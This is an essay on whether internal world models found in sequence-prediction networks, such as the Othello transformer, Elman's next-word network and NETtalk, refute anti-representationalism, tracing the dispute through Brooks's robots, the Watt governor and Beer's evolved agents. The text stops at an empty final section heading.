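# World models found inside sequence-prediction networks, and what they show against anti-representationalism

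## The dispute and the terms it uses

A sequence-prediction network is an artificial neural network trained only to predict the next item in a sequence, such as the next word of a text or the next move of a game. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained one on transcripts of Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8x8 board. The transcripts listed only the squares in the order of play (F5, D6, C3 and so on). The network received no picture of the board and no rules, and it started from random settings. Yet the researchers could work out from the numbers inside it which squares were empty, which held a black disc and which held a white one.

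A move in Othello turns over the opponent's discs that it traps, so a disc can change colour several times after a player places it. The list of moves doesn't include colours, so anyone who wants to know the state of the board has to replay the game. Training scored the network only on the move it predicted.

These findings bear on an older dispute about minds. Most cognitive scientists explain intelligent behaviour by inner states that stand for things. On this view, an animal finds its way home because something in its brain stands for the route. Anti-representationalism is the family of views that some or all intelligent behaviour does not involve such states, or at least need not be explained by them. A network with an internal model of a game board looks like a counterexample that researchers can inspect. The dispute also continues within AI research, where *Toward Enactive Artificial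 Intelligence* (2026) contrasts the view that perception builds inner representations with the enactive view that an agent brings forth a meaningful world by engaging bodily with its surroundings.

### Content, vehicle and covariation

In this dispute, a representation is an inner state that stands for something and can represent it accurately or inaccurately. Martínez (2025), in the encyclopedia entry *Mental Representation*, uses "content" for what a representation is about. Content has conditions under which it is true or accurate. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, uses "satisfaction condition" for the condition under which the state represents accurately. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries the content.

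Suppose a tree lived for 80 years, but drought kept it from forming a ring in four of them. A forester fells it, counts 76 rings and chalks "76 years" on the stump. The chalk marks are a vehicle. Their content is that the tree lived for 76 years, which is false. A carved inscription or a phrase in French could be a different vehicle with the same content. Any effect the chalk marks have, such as reflecting light into a passer-by's eye, they have because of their physical properties. Egan makes the general point that a representation has its causes and effects through its vehicle.

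The rings, unlike the chalked figure, covary with the tree's age, meaning that across many trees, more rings go with more years. Covariation is a lawful or statistical match between two states, and it does not by itself make either state true or false of the other. Growth and weather produced the 76 rings, and if the count doesn't match the tree's age, the mistake is the forester's for trusting it. Covariation also runs both ways, since a tree's age is as good a guide to its rings as the rings are to its age. The chalked figure is about the tree, but the tree is not about the figure. Martínez, who gives the example of the rings, adds that onlookers can use them to learn the tree's age but that nothing in the tree reads them. Many theorists therefore require a representation to have a consumer, which is another part of the system that uses the state.

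It is hard to explain how covariation could give rise to content, and some philosophers think nobody has done it. Roberts's *Radicalizing Enactivism*, a review of Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin's book of the same name, sets out the complaint that a reliable correspondence explains when an inner state will occur but leaves open what, if anything, that state "says". *An Enactive-Ecological Approach to Information and Uncertainty* makes the same point with smoke, which indicates fire without saying that there is one.

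### How the networks work

Li and colleagues used a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens as input. For Othello there are 60 possible tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc (the four in the centre start out full). For text, tokens are words or pieces of words. Millière and Buckner (2024) note in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part I* that GPT-4 takes in "metaphysics" as "met", "aph" and "ysics". The network turns each token into a list of numbers, passes these lists through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for each possible next token.

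Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. The weights start at random values. At each step, the network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training program compares them with the token that came next. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave that token, so it is zero if the probability was 1 and grows as the probability approaches 0. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this over a great many sequences. A pure sequence-prediction network is trained on this penalty alone. Commercial chatbots start as such networks but are then trained further using ratings of their answers.

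Activations are the numbers that a network's units take on while it processes a particular input. They change with every new move or word, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. A list of activations can be thought of as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. When researchers say that they found a board in the network, they mean in the activations, since the weights are the same for every game and could hardly contain the state of a particular one.

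In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) gave the name "residual stream" to what the layers of a transformer pass along. Each position in the sequence has its own stream, which starts as the token's initial list of numbers. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so after any layer the stream is the sum of the initial list and the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream does no processing itself. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel, from which layers "read" and to which they "write", and what one layer writes persists unless a later one cancels it. Attention heads, which are parts of the layers, carry information between positions, in these models only from earlier tokens to later ones. If an early layer has computed that the disc on E6 is now white, a later layer can get this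 information only through the stream, so the stream is the natural place to look for a representation of the board.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a separate, much smaller classifier or regressor that researchers train to read a chosen property off a network's activations. For Othello, they run games through the trained network and record its activations after each move, while an ordinary program works out the true board. The probe learns from some of these pairs to predict the state of a square from the activations, and the researchers test it on the rest. The simplest kind of probe takes a weighted sum of the activations. If that is enough to recover the property, the property has a linear encoding, meaning that the network stores it as a direction in activation space. A more complex probe can detect nonlinear patterns, but it may be computing the property itself rather than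 reading it from the network. To check for this, researchers often train the same probe on a network with random weights and see how much better it does on the trained one.

A successful probe shows only that a network's activations covary with the property being probed. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough apparatus might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word, because the pond doesn't use that information. A network might likewise hold traces of the board that don't affect its choice of move.

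An intervention is an edit to a network's activations during processing, made to see whether the output changes as predicted. In the crudest version, ablation, researchers switch off some units and observe what gets worse. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. In Millière and Buckner's example, a language model completes "The capital of Germany is" with some of its activations replaced by those it had when the sentence was about France. If the model answers "Paris", the answer depends on something the copied activations carried.

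Li and colleagues use a probe to guide the edit. They pick one square, say E6 with a white disc on it, and adjust the activations until the probe decodes a black disc there and no change elsewhere. They then run the remaining layers on the edited activations. The edited board has different legal moves from the real one, so they can check whether the network predicts the moves that are legal on the edited board. This is a far better test than ablation, because almost any damage to a network will make it play worse, but damage is unlikely to make it play correctly for a position that never arose in the game.

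### The refutation, written out

With these terms in place, the case against anti-representationalism can take the form of an argument:

1. The network's activations carry the state of the board: they covary with it closely enough for a probe to recover it.
2. The network uses those activations to succeed at its task: when researchers edit them, the predicted moves change to suit the edited board.
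3. States that carry information about a situation, and that a system uses in this way to succeed, are representations of that situation.
4. So the network succeeds by representing the board.
5. Anti-representationalists deny that such success comes by representing. So they are wrong.

This form of the argument is reconstructed from authors who were arguing against other views. Li and colleagues defend the claims about carrying and using, but they do so against the suspicion that language models merely memorise "surface statistics", a long list of correlations with no model of the process behind them. That suspicion is different from anti-representationalism, because a person can be sure that the network has not memorised its games and still doubt that anything in it is true or false of a board. Goldstein and Levinstein come closest to defending the third premise, in *Does ChatGPT Have a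 Mind?* (2026). They go through conditions that leading theories place on representation (for instance, that inner states carry information, that they cause behaviour, or that a selective process produced them) and argue that language models meet each one, with the Othello network as a case study. They hypothesise that activations refer to things and have truth conditions, but they are answering sceptics about language models in particular.

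The argument depends mostly on the third premise, because experiments can settle the first two but not this one. The network clearly has a stronger case than the tree in one respect, since its later layers use what earlier layers have put into the stream, while nothing in the tree reads the rings. But Millière and Buckner, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, list three things that mainstream theories require of an activation pattern. It should carry information about a feature, influence behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and be capable of misrepresenting the feature. The numbered argument does not cover misrepresentation. After an edit, the activations match a board other than the one in play. It is natural to call this an error, but doing so assumes that the activations were meant to match the real board. An opponent may reply that researchers have changed a cause and obtained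 a different effect. The philosopher William Ramsey similarly demands that a supposed representation do the job of one and not merely relay causes.

Machine-learning researchers use the word "representation" more loosely than philosophers do. Li and colleagues write that an accurate probe "suggests that a representation of the feature is encoded" in the activations. They also apply "internal representations" to the activations of any layer, including those of an untrained network with random weights. In this engineering sense, a representation is any state from which one can read information, whether or not that state can misrepresent anything. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, observes that much AI research assumes a representational outlook without grounding it in the philosophical literature. This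 usage is harmless within machine learning, but it makes the argument above ambiguous. If "representation" has the engineering sense, the third premise is trivially true and anti-representationalists have no reason to deny the conclusion. If it has the philosophers' sense, the conclusion does contradict them, but the premise needs its own defence.

Nor do anti-representationalists all deny the same thing. At least three claims go by the name.

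One anti-representationalist claim is that explaining intelligence does not require representations. Rodney Brooks, who built robots without internal models, and the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued for versions of this claim. Martínez illustrates it with a fielder who can catch a ball without calculating where it will land, by running so that the ball appears to move at a constant velocity.

Hutto and Myin defend radical enactivism, the view that basic minds have no content and that content arises only with social and linguistic practices. In *Extensive enactivism*, Hutto, Kirchhoff and Myin (2014) conclude from this that "where there is no content there are no vehicles of content".

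Another claim is that talk of representation is only a convenient description, and Egan holds a version of it. She accepts that the vehicles are real, but treats their content as a "gloss" that theorists put on a computational theory to connect it with the ability they set out to explain.

The board in the network most threatens the claim that representations are never needed, since one clear case of success by representing would refute it. A single case proves little against the more modest claim that much intelligent behaviour happens without representations, and this case concerns an artificial network, while most of the theorists had animals and people in mind. A radical enactivist can accept every experimental result and still reject the third premise, because radical enactivism already allows basic minds to have inner states that covary with the world and guide behaviour without being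 true or false.

Egan could even say that the network represents the board, because this is a handy way to explain its legal moves, and still deny that the content contributes anything beyond what the activations and their covariation with the board already do. Her own example is the inner state that triggers a frog's tongue. She argues that the theorist's explanatory purpose decides whether we say it represents a fly, frog food or a small dark moving thing. "Fly" suits a theorist who studies the frog's place in its environment, and "small dark moving thing" suits one who studies its visual mechanism. The computational theory itself consists of the function the system computes, the steps by which it computes it, and the covariations between its states and the world. To refute her, an experiment would have to show that the content contributes something more.

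## 1986–2000: what was found in the hidden units of early networks

Researchers have looked inside trained networks for about as long as they have used back-propagation, which became popular in 1986 and is still used to train nearly all networks. Back-propagation works backwards from the error at the output, layer by layer, to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. It can therefore train hidden units, which sit between the inputs and outputs, without anyone specifying their correct values. This meant that researchers did not choose what the hidden units would come to respond to.

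### Features that nobody supplied

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network on two invented family trees, one English and one Italian. Each had twelve people arranged in the same structure, so every English person had an Italian counterpart. Together the trees yielded 104 facts, such as "Colin has an aunt called Jennifer". The network received a person and a relationship ("Colin", "has aunt") and had to activate the output unit for everyone who completed the fact, in effect supplying the last item of a three-item sequence.

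Each person had a separate input unit, so the input did not encode that Colin was English, young or male. The 24 person units fed six hidden units, and 12 relationship units fed another six. Two further hidden layers, of 12 and 6 units, led to the 24 outputs. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts, going through them 1,500 times, and then examined the weights from the person units to their six hidden units. One hidden unit distinguished the English from the Italians. Another tracked generation, with an intermediate level of activity for the middle one, and another tracked the branch of the family. None of the six tracked sex. Hinton's explanation is that the relationship already determines the sex of the answer (an aunt is always a woman), so the first person's sex did not help predict the answer.

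He also tested the network on the four facts he had left out. It got all four right in one run and three in another that started from different random weights. Simple associations between inputs and outputs would have favoured wrong answers, because during training the person given as input had appeared only with other answers. So the network had learned something about how the trees are organised, although eight test answers are a small sample.

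Hinton wanted to avoid "awkward questions about whether the network really understands what old means", so he suggested listing the people for whom a unit is active instead of saying that its activity means that a person is old. In the terms of this dispute, he reported what the unit's activity covaried with and made no claim about its content.

In *Analysis of Hidden Units in a Layered Network Trained to Classify Sonar Targets*, Gorman and Sejnowski (1988) trained networks to tell the sonar echo of a metal cylinder, standing in for a mine, from that of a rock. They used the weights to identify features of the signal that particular hidden units had come to extract. The notes that accompany their data, *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, list 208 echoes, each described by 60 numbers for the energy in different frequency bands. In one series of tests, they trained the networks on half the echoes and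 tested them on the other half, with both halves covering the full range of angles. Networks without hidden units classified 73.1% of the test echoes correctly. Two hidden units raised this to 85.7% and twelve to 90.4%, while 24 did slightly worse than twelve. Three trained people scored between 88% and 97%, possibly helped by information missing from the 60 numbers.

### NETtalk and cluster analysis

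The other study, *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (1987), produced NETtalk, a network that learned to turn English spelling into speech sounds. Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained it to produce the sound of the middle letter in a seven-letter window. It had 203 input units (29 for each letter position), 80 hidden units, 26 output units and 18,629 weights. The version they analysed had reached 95% accuracy on 1,000 common English words.

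A few of the hidden units were easy to describe, such as one that responded only to vowels, but most contributed to several regularities at once. Any given letter strongly activated about a fifth of the hidden units. Examining the units one by one, as Hinton had done, would therefore have missed most of the regularities. Sejnowski and Rosenberg instead treated the activity of all 80 units as a point in an 80-dimensional space. They averaged these points for each of the 79 pairings of a letter with a sound (such as "c" pronounced as in "cat") and applied cluster analysis to the averages.

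Cluster analysis sorts points into a tree according to how far apart they are. The distance between two points is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. Suppose a network has only two hidden units, and four words produce the activations cat (0.9, 0.2), dog (0.8, 0.3), chase (0.1, 0.8) and see (0.3, 0.9). A program calculates all six distances and joins the closest pair, cat and dog, which are 0.14 apart. It then treats them as one group and joins the next closest pair, chase and see, which are 0.22 apart. To join the two groups, it needs a rule for measuring the distance between them. Sejnowski and Rosenberg used the distance between the two members furthest apart, which here is 1.0, from cat to chase. The height of each join in the tree shows the distance at which it happened.

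A person labels the branches "noun" and "verb" only after cluster analysis has produced the tree. A probe, by contrast, requires researchers to choose a property beforehand. But cluster analysis will make a tree out of any set of points, even random ones, so the evidence is how well the branches match a classification not used in the clustering.

NETtalk's tree separated the vowels completely from the consonants. The vowels grouped mainly by letter, while the consonants grouped more by similarity of sound. Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks trained from different random weights. The final weights were completely different, but the trees were the same apart from some details. This is probably the study's most important result, because it suggests that the arrangement of the activations depends on the task rather than on the random starting weights.

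The split between vowels and consonants is less surprising than it looks, because Sejnowski and Rosenberg had coded the correct outputs by features such as voicing and vowel height. The targets for different vowels therefore already resembled one another, and a network can most easily produce similar outputs from similar hidden patterns. Hinton's network is better evidence on this point, since each person had a single unit at both the input and the output, and neither coding marked generation or family branch.

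### Elman's next-word network

These three networks learned from answers that people had supplied. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, trained a network to predict the next item in a sequence, so the sequence itself provided the answers. Researchers later trained the Othello network and today's language models on the same task, which makes Elman's study the direct forerunner of that work.

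A network that receives one word at a time needs a memory of the earlier ones. Elman added context units, which hold a copy of the hidden activations from the previous step. The hidden units receive this copy along with the current word, so their state can depend on everything that came before. Networks with such a loop are called recurrent. Millière and Buckner write that recurrent networks were slow to train and handled long texts poorly, and that the transformer, introduced in 2017, dealt with both problems by processing all its input words in parallel.

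For his main experiment, Elman had a program generate 10,000 sentences of two or three words from 29 nouns and verbs and a set of templates. One template combined a human noun, a verb of eating and a food ("man eat cookie"), and another combined an aggressive animal, a verb of destruction and something fragile ("dragon smash plate"). He joined the sentences into a stream of 27,354 words, with no markers between them. Every word had its own input unit, so the input for "cat" was no more similar to the input for "dog" than to the input for "smash". The network had 31 inputs, 150 hidden units, 150 context units and 31 outputs, and it went through the stream six times.

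No network could always predict the exact next word, since several foods can follow "man eat". Elman therefore calculated from the sentences how often each word followed a given beginning, and compared the network's outputs with these frequencies. The network had learned roughly which words were likely to come next. The root mean squared error was 0.053, and the average cosine of the angle between the outputs and the frequencies was 0.916, where 1 would mean identical proportions.

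Elman then froze the weights, ran the stream through the network again and averaged the hidden activations for each word. Cluster analysis of the 29 averages gave a tree with two main branches, verbs and nouns. The verbs divided into those that always take an object, those that never do and those that sometimes do. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, the animate ones into humans and animals, and the animals into large and small. Among the inanimate nouns, breakable things and foods formed separate groups.

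Tony Plate pointed out to Elman that the averages used to build the tree could be similar for words of the same class even in a network that had learned nothing. Hidden activations depend partly on the preceding words, and words of the same class tend to follow the same words. Elman also clustered each occurrence separately, without averaging, and reports that the tree was the same, with no occurrence of any word in another word's branch. That rules out some ways averaging could mislead, but it doesn't show how much of the grouping was due to training. He could have found out by also clustering the activations of an untrained network.

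In another test, he put a new word, "zog", wherever "man" would have occurred in 10,000 new sentences, and ran them through the network without further training. In the new tree, "zog" stood in the same relation to the other words as "man" had in the old one. The network had never learned anything about "zog", so the word's place in the tree must have come from the words before it.

Elman's result partly resembles finding a board inside a network trained on Othello moves. In both cases, a structure that the network never received had generated the sequences, and researchers who knew that structure could look for it in the activations. But Othello moves are about a board that changes with each move, while Elman's sentences described no situation at all. Being an animal noun in his small language amounted to appearing in certain places in a sentence. Elman himself wrote that "the content of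 the categories is not known to the network", and he passed on James McClelland's comparison of the task to learning a language by listening to the radio. Elman found a model of how words are used in sentences, and it would be a stretch to call it a world model.

Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991), in *Graded State Machines*, trained networks of Elman's design on strings of letters from a small artificial grammar, in which each node determined which letters could come next. When a network had the minimum number of hidden units, its hidden patterns came to correspond to the nodes, though a network could predict perfectly without this correspondence. A successful network must be in different states when different letters can follow, because its output depends on its state. But it can represent one node with many different patterns, in which case the researcher's description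 of the structure matches the network's states only loosely.

### Content as a position in a space

Paul Churchland built a theory of content on results of this kind. In *A Neurocomputational Perspective* (1989), he proposed that what an activation pattern represents depends on its position in the space of possible patterns, a view philosophers call state-space semantics. The sonar network was one of his main examples. Training divides its hidden activation space into a region for mines and a region for rocks, each with a typical pattern near the middle, and the network classifies a new echo as a mine if its pattern falls in the mine region. Networks that divide the space in the same way can have different weights, which fits what Sejnowski and Rosenberg found in their three networks.

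If Churchland is right, the content of a network's state is its position in activation space, so cluster analysis and probes would reveal content directly. This would strengthen the argument against anti-representationalism where it most needs support.

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in *Holism* (1992) that Churchland's theory gives no way of saying when two individuals share a content. A position is a list of coordinates, which mean nothing apart from their axes, and here each axis is the activity of one hidden unit. The point (0.9, 0.2) in one network therefore has no relation to the point (0.9, 0.2) in another unless their units correspond. If one network has 80 hidden units and the other 120, no point in the first space has the same coordinates as any point in the second. Brains presumably differ at least as much. Churchland could label each axis with the property that its unit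 responds to, but then the labels would determine the content, and he would still have to explain what makes them correct.

Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell answered part of this objection in *Content and Cluster Analysis* (2000) by comparing the distances between points instead of their coordinates. They presented the same samples to two networks, calculated the distance between every pair of samples in each network's hidden space, and correlated the two lists of distances. Four samples give six distances however many hidden units a network has. If every distance in one network is twice the corresponding distance in the other, the correlation is 1, because the points form the same shape at different sizes. If pairs that are close together in one network are no closer than average in the other, the correlation is around 0. Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to classify colours, using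 different input encodings and different numbers of hidden units, and found that the networks arranged the colours similarly in their hidden layers.

So Fodor and Lepore were wrong that spaces with different axes can't be meaningfully compared. Their worry about labels is harder to answer. Comparing the distances requires matching the points in one network to those in the other, and Laakso and Cottrell paired the points that the same colour sample had produced. Fodor and Lepore could reply that what a pattern is about is then determined by the colour that causes it, and that the shape of the space shows only how the patterns relate to one another. It also matters that all the networks had learned the same classification, which by itself pushes samples of one colour together and samples of different colours apart.

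### Networks without beliefs

William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon thought that networks of this sort threatened an everyday assumption about minds. *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990) starts from the way people explain actions by particular beliefs. Someone might take an umbrella because she believes it will rain, even though she also believes it goes well with her coat. This explanation can be true only if the two beliefs are separate states, so that one can produce the action while the other plays no part.

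Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) trained a small network to classify 16 propositions, such as "dogs have fur", as true or false. The information was spread over all the weights, and the same weights took part in every judgement. They argued that it therefore made no sense to ask which stored proposition had played a causal role in a given judgement. They then trained another network on the same propositions plus one more. Its weights differed from the first network's throughout, and no separate part stored the added proposition. They concluded that if human memory works like this, people don't have beliefs as we ordinarily think of them.

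Cluster analysis had found quite distinct states in the activations, but Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued against identifying such states with beliefs, because an activation pattern lasts only while the network is processing an input, whereas a person goes on believing that dogs have fur while thinking about something else. This objection seems right. They also claimed that two networks may learn the same propositions and have nothing psychologically interesting in common. That claim looks weaker after NETtalk and Laakso and Cottrell's work, since networks with very different weights can share an arrangement of activations.

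The argument concerns discrete, lasting states with the content of whole propositions, so it is not an anti-representationalist argument. A network could lack such states and still represent a person's generation, vowels or the squares of a board.

### Responding to a feature and representing it

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), Ramsey charged that researchers called hidden units representations because the units responded to features of the input, without showing that the units functioned as representations. This is part of what he calls the job description challenge. The modellers' language gave grounds for the charge. Hinton wrote in *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, a review of training methods, that internal units "come to represent important features of the task domain". When Sejnowski and Rosenberg identified a unit that responded only to vowels, they had observed only its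 responses.

In NETtalk and in Elman's network, the input can affect the output only through the hidden units, so any information about a letter or word that the network uses to produce its output must pass through them. But the particular groups found by a cluster analysis may not matter to the output. The distance between two activation patterns counts differences in all 80 or 150 hidden units equally, while the weights leading to the output may amplify some of these differences and cancel others. Two groups of words could therefore lie far apart because of differences that hardly affect the next prediction.

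To settle this, researchers would have needed to intervene systematically on the activations. The closest these studies came was a test in which Sejnowski and Rosenberg added random amounts to NETtalk's weights. Changes of up to 0.5 in either direction made little difference, and its pronunciation worsened gradually as the changes grew larger. This shows that the network was robust to damage, but not what any given pattern of activity was for.

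Elman could have run a better experiment on his network by moving the hidden activations for "boy" to the region for verbs and checking whether the network then predicted the words that follow a verb. Because the context units copy the hidden layer, he could also have tracked how the edit affected later predictions. In 2022, Li and colleagues made this kind of edit to a network's representation of the squares of an Othello board.

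## 1991–2003: the case for intelligence without internal models

While Elman and others were interpreting hidden units, some researchers asked whether intelligent behaviour needs internal representations at all. They drew evidence from working robots, a steam engine's governor and, later, small simulated animals.

### Brooks's robots

Most mobile robots of the 1980s repeatedly took sensor readings, built a model of their surroundings, planned a route through the model and then moved. Any mistake in the model spoiled the plan, and a slow robot might follow a plan for a room that had since changed. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, removed the central model and built his robots in layers, each of which connected sensors to motors and produced a complete behaviour.

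His robot Allen had a ring of sonar sensors and three layers. The bottom layer kept it from hitting things by treating each echo as a force pushing the robot away, adding up the forces and moving the robot accordingly. The second layer made Allen wander. It chose a random heading every few seconds, adjusted it for the same repulsive forces and used the adjusted heading to override the bottom layer's steering. The third looked for distant open places and steered towards them, switching off the wandering while it did so. All three ran at once. If someone stepped in front of Allen, it moved aside without identifying a person or recording where the person stood.

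Another robot from Brooks's laboratory, Herbert, searched offices for empty drink cans and collected them. Its modules did not send each other messages. The module that detected cans turned the robot to face one, and the robot stopped. The arm's module monitored the wheels and began to reach when they stopped turning, whereas a conventional program would have stored the fact that a can was ahead and passed it to the arm. The fingers closed when something broke an infrared beam between them.

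Brooks concluded in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that explicit models get in the way of simple intelligence, and that it is better to "use the world as its own model". A robot that can look again doesn't need to store what it saw, and the world, unlike a stored model, is never out of date. He also argued that perceiving and moving are the hard part of intelligence, because evolution took far longer to produce animals that could do both than to get from there to language and reasoning. He inferred that language and reasoning should be fairly easy to add. Brooks's robots are good evidence that a machine can get around an office without a map, but they did nothing to test his larger inference about language and reasoning.

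In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), Brooks explained that he rejected explicit representations of goals and the traditional schemes of AI, which keep an objective record of every object, but allowed "representations which are partial models of the world". Readers often took him to reject representations of every kind, a criticism he called "invalid". Jordanous (2020) quotes his reply in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*.

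### The two governors

Van Gelder made a more general argument in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), using a problem from early steam power. An engine driving several looms should keep a steady speed even when someone connects another, so something has to adjust the steam.

Van Gelder first imagined a computational governor. It measures the flywheel's speed and compares it with the desired speed. If they differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates the required change in pressure and the valve adjustment that would produce it, and adjusts the valve. Then it starts again. Separate parts handle separate subtasks, and the parts pass each other numbers that stand for the speed and the pressure.

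James Watt's centrifugal governor does the job without calculating anything. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each of which has a metal ball at its end. As the spindle speeds up, the arms swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. As it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. If θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical and ω is the speed of the engine, the arms obey this equation:

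d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r(dθ/dt)

The left side is the acceleration of the angle. The first term on the right is the outward effect of the rotation, where n is the gearing between engine and spindle. The second is the pull of gravity, where g is gravitational acceleration and l is the length of the arms. The third is friction at the hinges, which grows with the speed at which the arms rise or fall and stops them from swinging indefinitely.

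If the engine runs at a constant speed, the arms settle where the first two terms cancel, at cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). Arms half a metre long on a spindle turning 60 times a minute settle at about 60° from the vertical, and at 70 turns a minute they settle at about 69°. So at equilibrium the angle covaries with the speed. But while the speed is changing, the equation gives only the acceleration of the arms. The angle then also depends on where the arms were and how fast they were moving, so the same engine speed can occur with different angles.

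The equation treats ω as given, but the arms also affect ω, because their angle θ sets the valve, which affects the engine's speed. A second equation, for the change in ω, therefore depends on θ through the valve setting. Such systems, in which each quantity helps determine how the other changes, are called coupled.

Van Gelder accepted that a representation is a state that stands in for something and so enables a system to behave appropriately towards it. He denied that the angle of the governor's arms is one, for four reasons. First, standard explanations of the governor never mention representations, so the notion has no explanatory use here. Second, a correlation between arm angle and engine speed would not be enough for representation. Third, the two are not properly correlated anyway, because the arms lag behind the engine except at equilibrium. Fourth, and most deeply, angle and speed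 determine each other continuously, and he thought representation was "just the wrong sort of conceptual tool" for describing that relationship.

### Bechtel's reply

Bechtel's *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998) argues that the angle of the governor's arms does represent the flywheel's speed, because the valve uses it as a stand-in. Bechtel agreed with the theorists who require a consumer that a representation needs a user. The flywheel's speed can't open or close a valve directly, so Watt added the spindle and arms to put the speed into a form that could. Anyone explaining the governor to a beginner would start by pointing out that the arms register the speed, and this makes the angle a representation even though engineers never use the word.

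Correlation with engine speed would not by itself make the arm angle a representation, but the valve also uses the angle to control the steam. Bechtel treated the angle's lag behind the speed as partial misrepresentation, which any representation must be capable of. He saw no reason why a state could not stand in for something it also influences.

Bechtel seems to have the better argument about the lag and the coupling. In *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation*, Isaac complains that opponents of representation rely too much on intuitions about the governor. He recommends comparing cognition with analog computers such as the MONIAC, which modelled a national economy with water flowing between tanks. The flows were continuous and affected one another, yet economists used the water to represent money. So continuous, mutual influence can't by itself rule out representation.

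It is harder to say what the angle represents. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, shows that, contrary to most accounts, the governor doesn't hold the engine at a constant speed, because the speed still depends slightly on the load. An extra loom requires more steam, so the valve must stay wider open and the arms must hang lower, which they do only if the engine runs a little slower. Weinberger therefore describes the governor's function as matching the supply of steam to demand. If he is right, it is as reasonable to say that the angle represents the load as the speed. According to Bechtel, the valve uses the angle, but it uses it in the same way under either description.

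### An agent analysed by its dynamics

The governor is not a cognitive system, and van Gelder never claimed that it was. Randall Beer studied simulated agents that do slightly more, which he produced with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm scores many networks on a task, makes varied copies of the best ones and repeats this over many generations. Nobody decides in advance whether the network will contain representations. In *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, Fitzpatrick reports Beer's suggestion that careful analysis of such agents could provide empirical data on what representation contributes to cognition.

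In Beer's *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), a model agent had to catch falling circular objects and avoid diamond-shaped ones. It scanned each object by moving from side to side beneath it, then either stayed to catch it or moved away. Beer analysed this behaviour as a single process involving the network, the body and the object, although Clark notes in a commentary, *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, that such behaviour looks at first like a good candidate for the traditional approach of dividing a problem into parts.

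A later study shows the method more simply. Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer (2007) evolved agents that encountered two smells and two kinds of food, one edible and one inedible. Each smell preceded one kind of food, but the pairing reversed at unpredictable times. The agent had to open its mouth for edible food and keep it shut otherwise, and it received a positive or negative signal depending on what it ate. The simplest successful agents had three neurons.

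The network's equations determine how the activity of the three neurons changes for a given input. The researchers first held an input constant, for instance by leaving a smell on, and found the states towards which the network settled, called attractors. In normal trials the smell soon stops, so the network heads towards one attractor and then turns towards another when the input changes. The researchers then recorded the network's state at the end of every smell and every feedback signal. These states fell into separate clusters, much as the word averages did in Elman's network.

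The researchers traced which signal moved the network from one cluster to another, which let them draw a finite state machine, a diagram with a few states and rules for moving between them. It contained two loops, one for each pairing of smell and food, and negative feedback moved the agent from one loop to the other. No sensor indicated which pairing was in force, but the agent's internal state tracked the pairing and affected when it opened its mouth, so Bechtel would have to call that state a representation.

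So a dynamical analysis can end with inner states that closely resemble the representational states it was supposed to replace. Van Gelder and his co-author Robert Port had allowed that the states and attractors of a dynamical system might represent things. They objected to treating representations as symbols on which the system's rules operate. Zednik (2011) also argues that some dynamical models, including Beer's 2003 agent, explain behaviour by identifying parts and what they do, as conventional models do.

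### A debate without a test

In *Representationalism versus anti-representationalism*, Haselager, de Groot and van Rappard (2003) took up Cliff and Noble's question of how we would recognise internal representations if evolution produced a creature that used them. They argued that cognitive science has no agreed test for this, so neither side can win the debate by producing systems.

Van Gelder and Bechtel agreed on how the Watt governor works and that a representation is a stand-in, but they disagreed about whether the governor contains representations. Bechtel admitted that his notion makes representations "fairly ubiquitous". He found them even in fermentation, where the amount of the molecule ADP carries information about whether a cell needs more energy. Under a notion this broad, anti-representationalists could hardly find a successful system without representations. But they can just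 as easily dismiss any example of a representation by making their definition stricter.

Van Gelder's *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (1998) defended the claim that cognitive agents are dynamical systems as "an open empirical hypothesis". It may well be one, but the claim that such agents lack representations is empirical only if something would count as finding a representation.

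An intervention like the one on the Othello network would not have settled the matter. If someone props up the governor's arms by hand, the valve closes and the engine slows, as if it had been running too fast, which is what raised arms normally indicate. Anyone who thinks a successful edit proves representation must therefore either accept that the governor represents speed or name something else that the network has and the governor lacks.

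Chemero (2000), in *Anti-representationalism and the dynamical stance*, separated two claims in the dispute. The first is that cognitive systems contain no representations, which Chemero thought probably false if a representation is defined by the function of a state. The second is about whether calling a state a representation helps explain the system. If the equations already account for everything the governor does, it is unclear what we learn by adding that the angle represents the speed. Finding more states that act as stand-ins would not settle this second question.

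### Tracking what a system cannot sense

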